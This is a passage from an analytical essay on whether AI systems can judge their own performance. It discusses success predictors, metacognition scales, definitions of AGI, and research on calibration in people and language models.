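| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Zhou and colleagues trained a Llama model to predict success from the text of the question. It did equally well at ranking familiar kinds of question, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks. They also cite earlier work to say that models' own uncertainty estimates are no better than those of outside predictors, but they didn't test this on their own questions.

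These are good results, but part of the task was easy. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27.2% on a set of chemistry questions to 98.9% on date arithmetic, so a predictor could rank the questions fairly well just by recognising which benchmark each one came from. This doesn't work on a new benchmark, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure for a system that must handle unfamiliar work.

The predictor also depends on thousands of graded answers from the model it predicts, so although it is separate from that model, it contains a detailed record of what the model can do. Its only input is the question, so it doesn't account for problems that an agent discovers halfway through a job.

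Some evidence suggests that a model can judge its own performance better than a separate assessor can. Yang and colleagues compared self-assessing models, which they trained by reinforcement learning, against separate assessors, which were either probes or small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged. The separate assessors made worse decisions in both mathematics and science. In science, their macro F1 was 0.51 to 0.56, against 0.66 to 0.67 for the self-assessing models. However, the researchers also trained the two groups differently, so the gap may not be due entirely to whether the assessor was separate.

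### Whether the predictor counts as part of the system

A predictor is a problem for the argument only if it is outside the system being tested. Burnell and colleagues think that testers should evaluate a system as a whole, including any built-in tools. The human brain also has specialised modules, developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may not be separable, and results for a model without its tools are a poor guide to how the complete product will perform.

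On this view, a coding agent with a built-in success predictor can assess itself, even if its underlying language model can't. If the programmer instead bought the predictor separately and ran it before assigning each job, the agent would not count as assessing itself. The predictor would be equally useful to the programmer either way, so the distinction affects only how the system is classified.

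Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that, if tools count, the same model becomes more intelligent when somebody builds better software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A system that searches the web for a historical date is using search rather than memory. A system that looks up its past success rate on "database bugs, medium difficulty" may give an excellent forecast without monitoring anything. At the very least, they write, people who take the same test for comparison should have the same tools. For self-assessment, that would mean letting them consult their own records.

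Excluding such a lookup would be odd, though, because both DeepMind papers define intelligence by what a system accomplishes, not how. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a general system's *model* must know its limits, but it is much weaker against the claim that this knowledge must be somewhere in the system.

### A scale for judging what one knows

ADeLe itself includes metacognition. One of the 18 scales, "Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns", rates how hard it is to tell whether one knows the answer. Zhou and colleagues give examples for each level:

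| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Naming the usual colour of the daytime sky |
| 1 | Adding two large numbers and saying whether the sum is right |
| 3 | Sorting the facts in a passage about the American Civil War into those one could confirm and those one would have to look up |
| 4 | Deciding which diagnoses one can rule out for a patient with fever, fatigue and joint pain |
| 5+ | Predicting how much a hospital's risk model will lose in accuracy over six months |

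The addition example tests self-assessment directly, because a model earns the point for correctly judging whether its answer is right, even when the answer is wrong. But ADeLe takes its questions from existing benchmarks and scores the model on whether its answers are correct. A model with high ability on this scale solves problems for which knowing one's limits would help, but it may not be right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

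*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses ADeLe scores for 21 models and finds that at least one has passed level 5 on every dimension, including metacognition. Models that score very high on metacognition could still be badly overconfident, since nobody asked them for a confidence estimate. Scores above 5 are also extrapolations, because the collection has no questions rated above that level. It also has no agent tasks.

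### Capable systems that misjudge themselves

Some very capable systems assess themselves badly, which challenges the argument more directly. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine open conjectures in geometric analysis, which hardly any person could do, but it greatly overestimated how many it would solve. In *AgentAbstain*, agents that could do a task were no better at recognising when they should abstain from the paired version. Across model families, better performance has only sometimes come with better forecasts.

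Burnell and colleagues would probably accept all of this but deny that the conjecture solver is fully general, however extraordinary its mathematics. They write that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence.

However, their scoring may not show the gap. They list ten abilities under metacognition, including confidence calibration, judging where a piece of information came from and choosing a good way to study. The simplest method they suggest is to combine the results of all the tasks within a faculty into one score. A system that is poor at calibration but does well on the other abilities could then still score higher than most people on metacognition. They also say researchers have yet to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

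The conjecture solver also may not be worse than people at predicting its own success, since people are overconfident on hard questions too. The natural comparison is with mathematicians predicting their own success on problems that are about as hard for them.

Burnell and colleagues instead propose giving the system and a representative sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting what percentage of the adults the system beats. This works for memory or reasoning, but it can give badly misleading results for self-assessment. If ordinary adults were asked for their chance of proving a conjecture in geometric analysis, most would say zero and be right. Their Brier score would be 0, better than the 0.351 of the model that solved nine of the problems, because it is easy to predict failure at a task they have no chance of doing.

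A fairer test would give each participant tasks that they complete about half the time, so people and systems would often get different tasks. Entrants to the metacognition track of Google DeepMind's 2026 Kaggle competition had to deal with this problem, which doesn't arise for tests of memory. When people and models happened to perform equally well, as people and ChatGPT-4 did at recognising sketches, their confidence in single answers was about equally informative, though ChatGPT judged its total score less accurately than people did.

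### What definitions of AGI require

Whether a system with poor self-assessment can count as generally intelligent depends largely on the definition. A 2007 book that helped to popularise the term AGI, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, described systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". By this definition, self-assessment matters only if the work goes badly without it. A company could meet the charter's definition with agents that never detect their own errors, if checking their work costs less than hiring people.

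*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper derives ten components of AGI from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities based on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each component is worth 10% of the total, and they are grouped under acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage the most serious weakness.

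None of the four headings is metacognition. Even if self-assessment took up a whole component, a system with none of it could score 90%. This conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' view that strength in nine faculties can't make up for weakness in the tenth. Adding up the components is better for tracking progress, but judging a system by its weakest faculty is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general".

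Research on people gives some reason to keep self-assessment separate from intelligence. A study of about 1,000 people found that how efficiently they judged their own decisions about what they saw was unrelated to their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A theory that groups abilities by how strongly they correlate would have little reason to group these two. But the study covered only judgements about perception. It also doesn't show that an intelligent agent can do without self-assessment, since people need eyesight for many tasks even though it isn't closely tied to reasoning ability.

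### One ability or many

The argument depends on self-assessment being a single ability that a system has or lacks. It could instead be a set of skills specific to different kinds of task, so that an agent might judge its Python fixes well and its legal summaries badly. Psychologists have debated for years whether self-assessment in people is one ability or many.

Researchers usually test many people on two tasks and check whether those who judge their own performance accurately on one also do so on the other. The table combines the results of 19 such experiments.

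| Tasks compared | Experiments | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of perception, such as sight and touch | 9 | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.76 |
| Perception and memory | 10 | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.21 |
| All | 19 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

People who can tell when their eyes have misled them can often do the same for their sense of touch, but this ability is a poor guide to whether they can tell a real memory from a false one. Brain injuries also suggest that judging perception and judging memory are separate abilities. Patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex made perceptual decisions as well as healthy people but judged those decisions less efficiently, while their judgements about memory were intact.

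The evidence for separate skills is not conclusive. Many experiments were small and used few trials per person, and noisy measurements push correlations towards zero. Some also compared different types of question, which can hide a shared ability. Brain imaging has found that in some regions the same activity patterns indicate confidence on both a memory task and a perceptual task, while in another region the patterns are specific to each task. People who are very confident on one task tend to be very confident on others, and this overall level of confidence seems to be more general than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

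There is less evidence for language models. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 trivia questions from four areas, using the probability of the answer's tokens as the model's confidence. Cacioli ran the model twice, once in a compressed form that stores its numbers less precisely to save memory.

| Area | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, higher precision |
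|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The order is the same both times, but the differences at higher precision are small. With 581 to 956 questions per area, a gap of 0.037 between arts and science could easily be chance, while the gap of 0.091 in the compressed model probably isn't. Metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, shifted much more, with arts going from the worst of the four areas to the best when only the precision changed. This is better evidence that the measure is flawed than that the skills are separate, particularly since open trivia questions don't offer the two alternatives that d′ requires.

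To improve the model's weakest area, Cacioli trained it to be more confident in its correct answers to science questions. The gap between its average confidence in right and wrong science answers doubled, but the gap also grew in the other three areas. Training on geography widened the gap more in science than in geography. The effect clearly wasn't limited to the area used in training. None of the planned comparisons showed a gain in meta-d′, a measure of self-assessment, but they were too imprecise to rule one out.

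Differences between subject areas within one model are a different kind of evidence from correlations across people. A model with a single, general ability to judge itself could still have a lower AUROC in science because the science questions give it fewer clues. Applying the method used with people would mean testing dozens of unrelated models and checking whether those that judge themselves well in history also do so in science.

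Training experiments also test whether self-assessment is a general ability, since a general ability should carry over to new subjects. The results are mixed. Yang and colleagues' models improved on Python problems after training on other subjects, but the probe and the P(IK) predictor trained on trivia often did badly on other kinds of question. As in people, self-assessment seems to carry over best between similar tasks.

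If that is right, a general system could have thousands of local self-assessment skills, just as it has thousands of other local skills, and a test in one subject would be weak evidence about the rest. This is a problem for the argument from generality, which began with tasks that nobody built the system for. A system most needs to know its limits on those tasks, but skills learned elsewhere are least likely to help with them.
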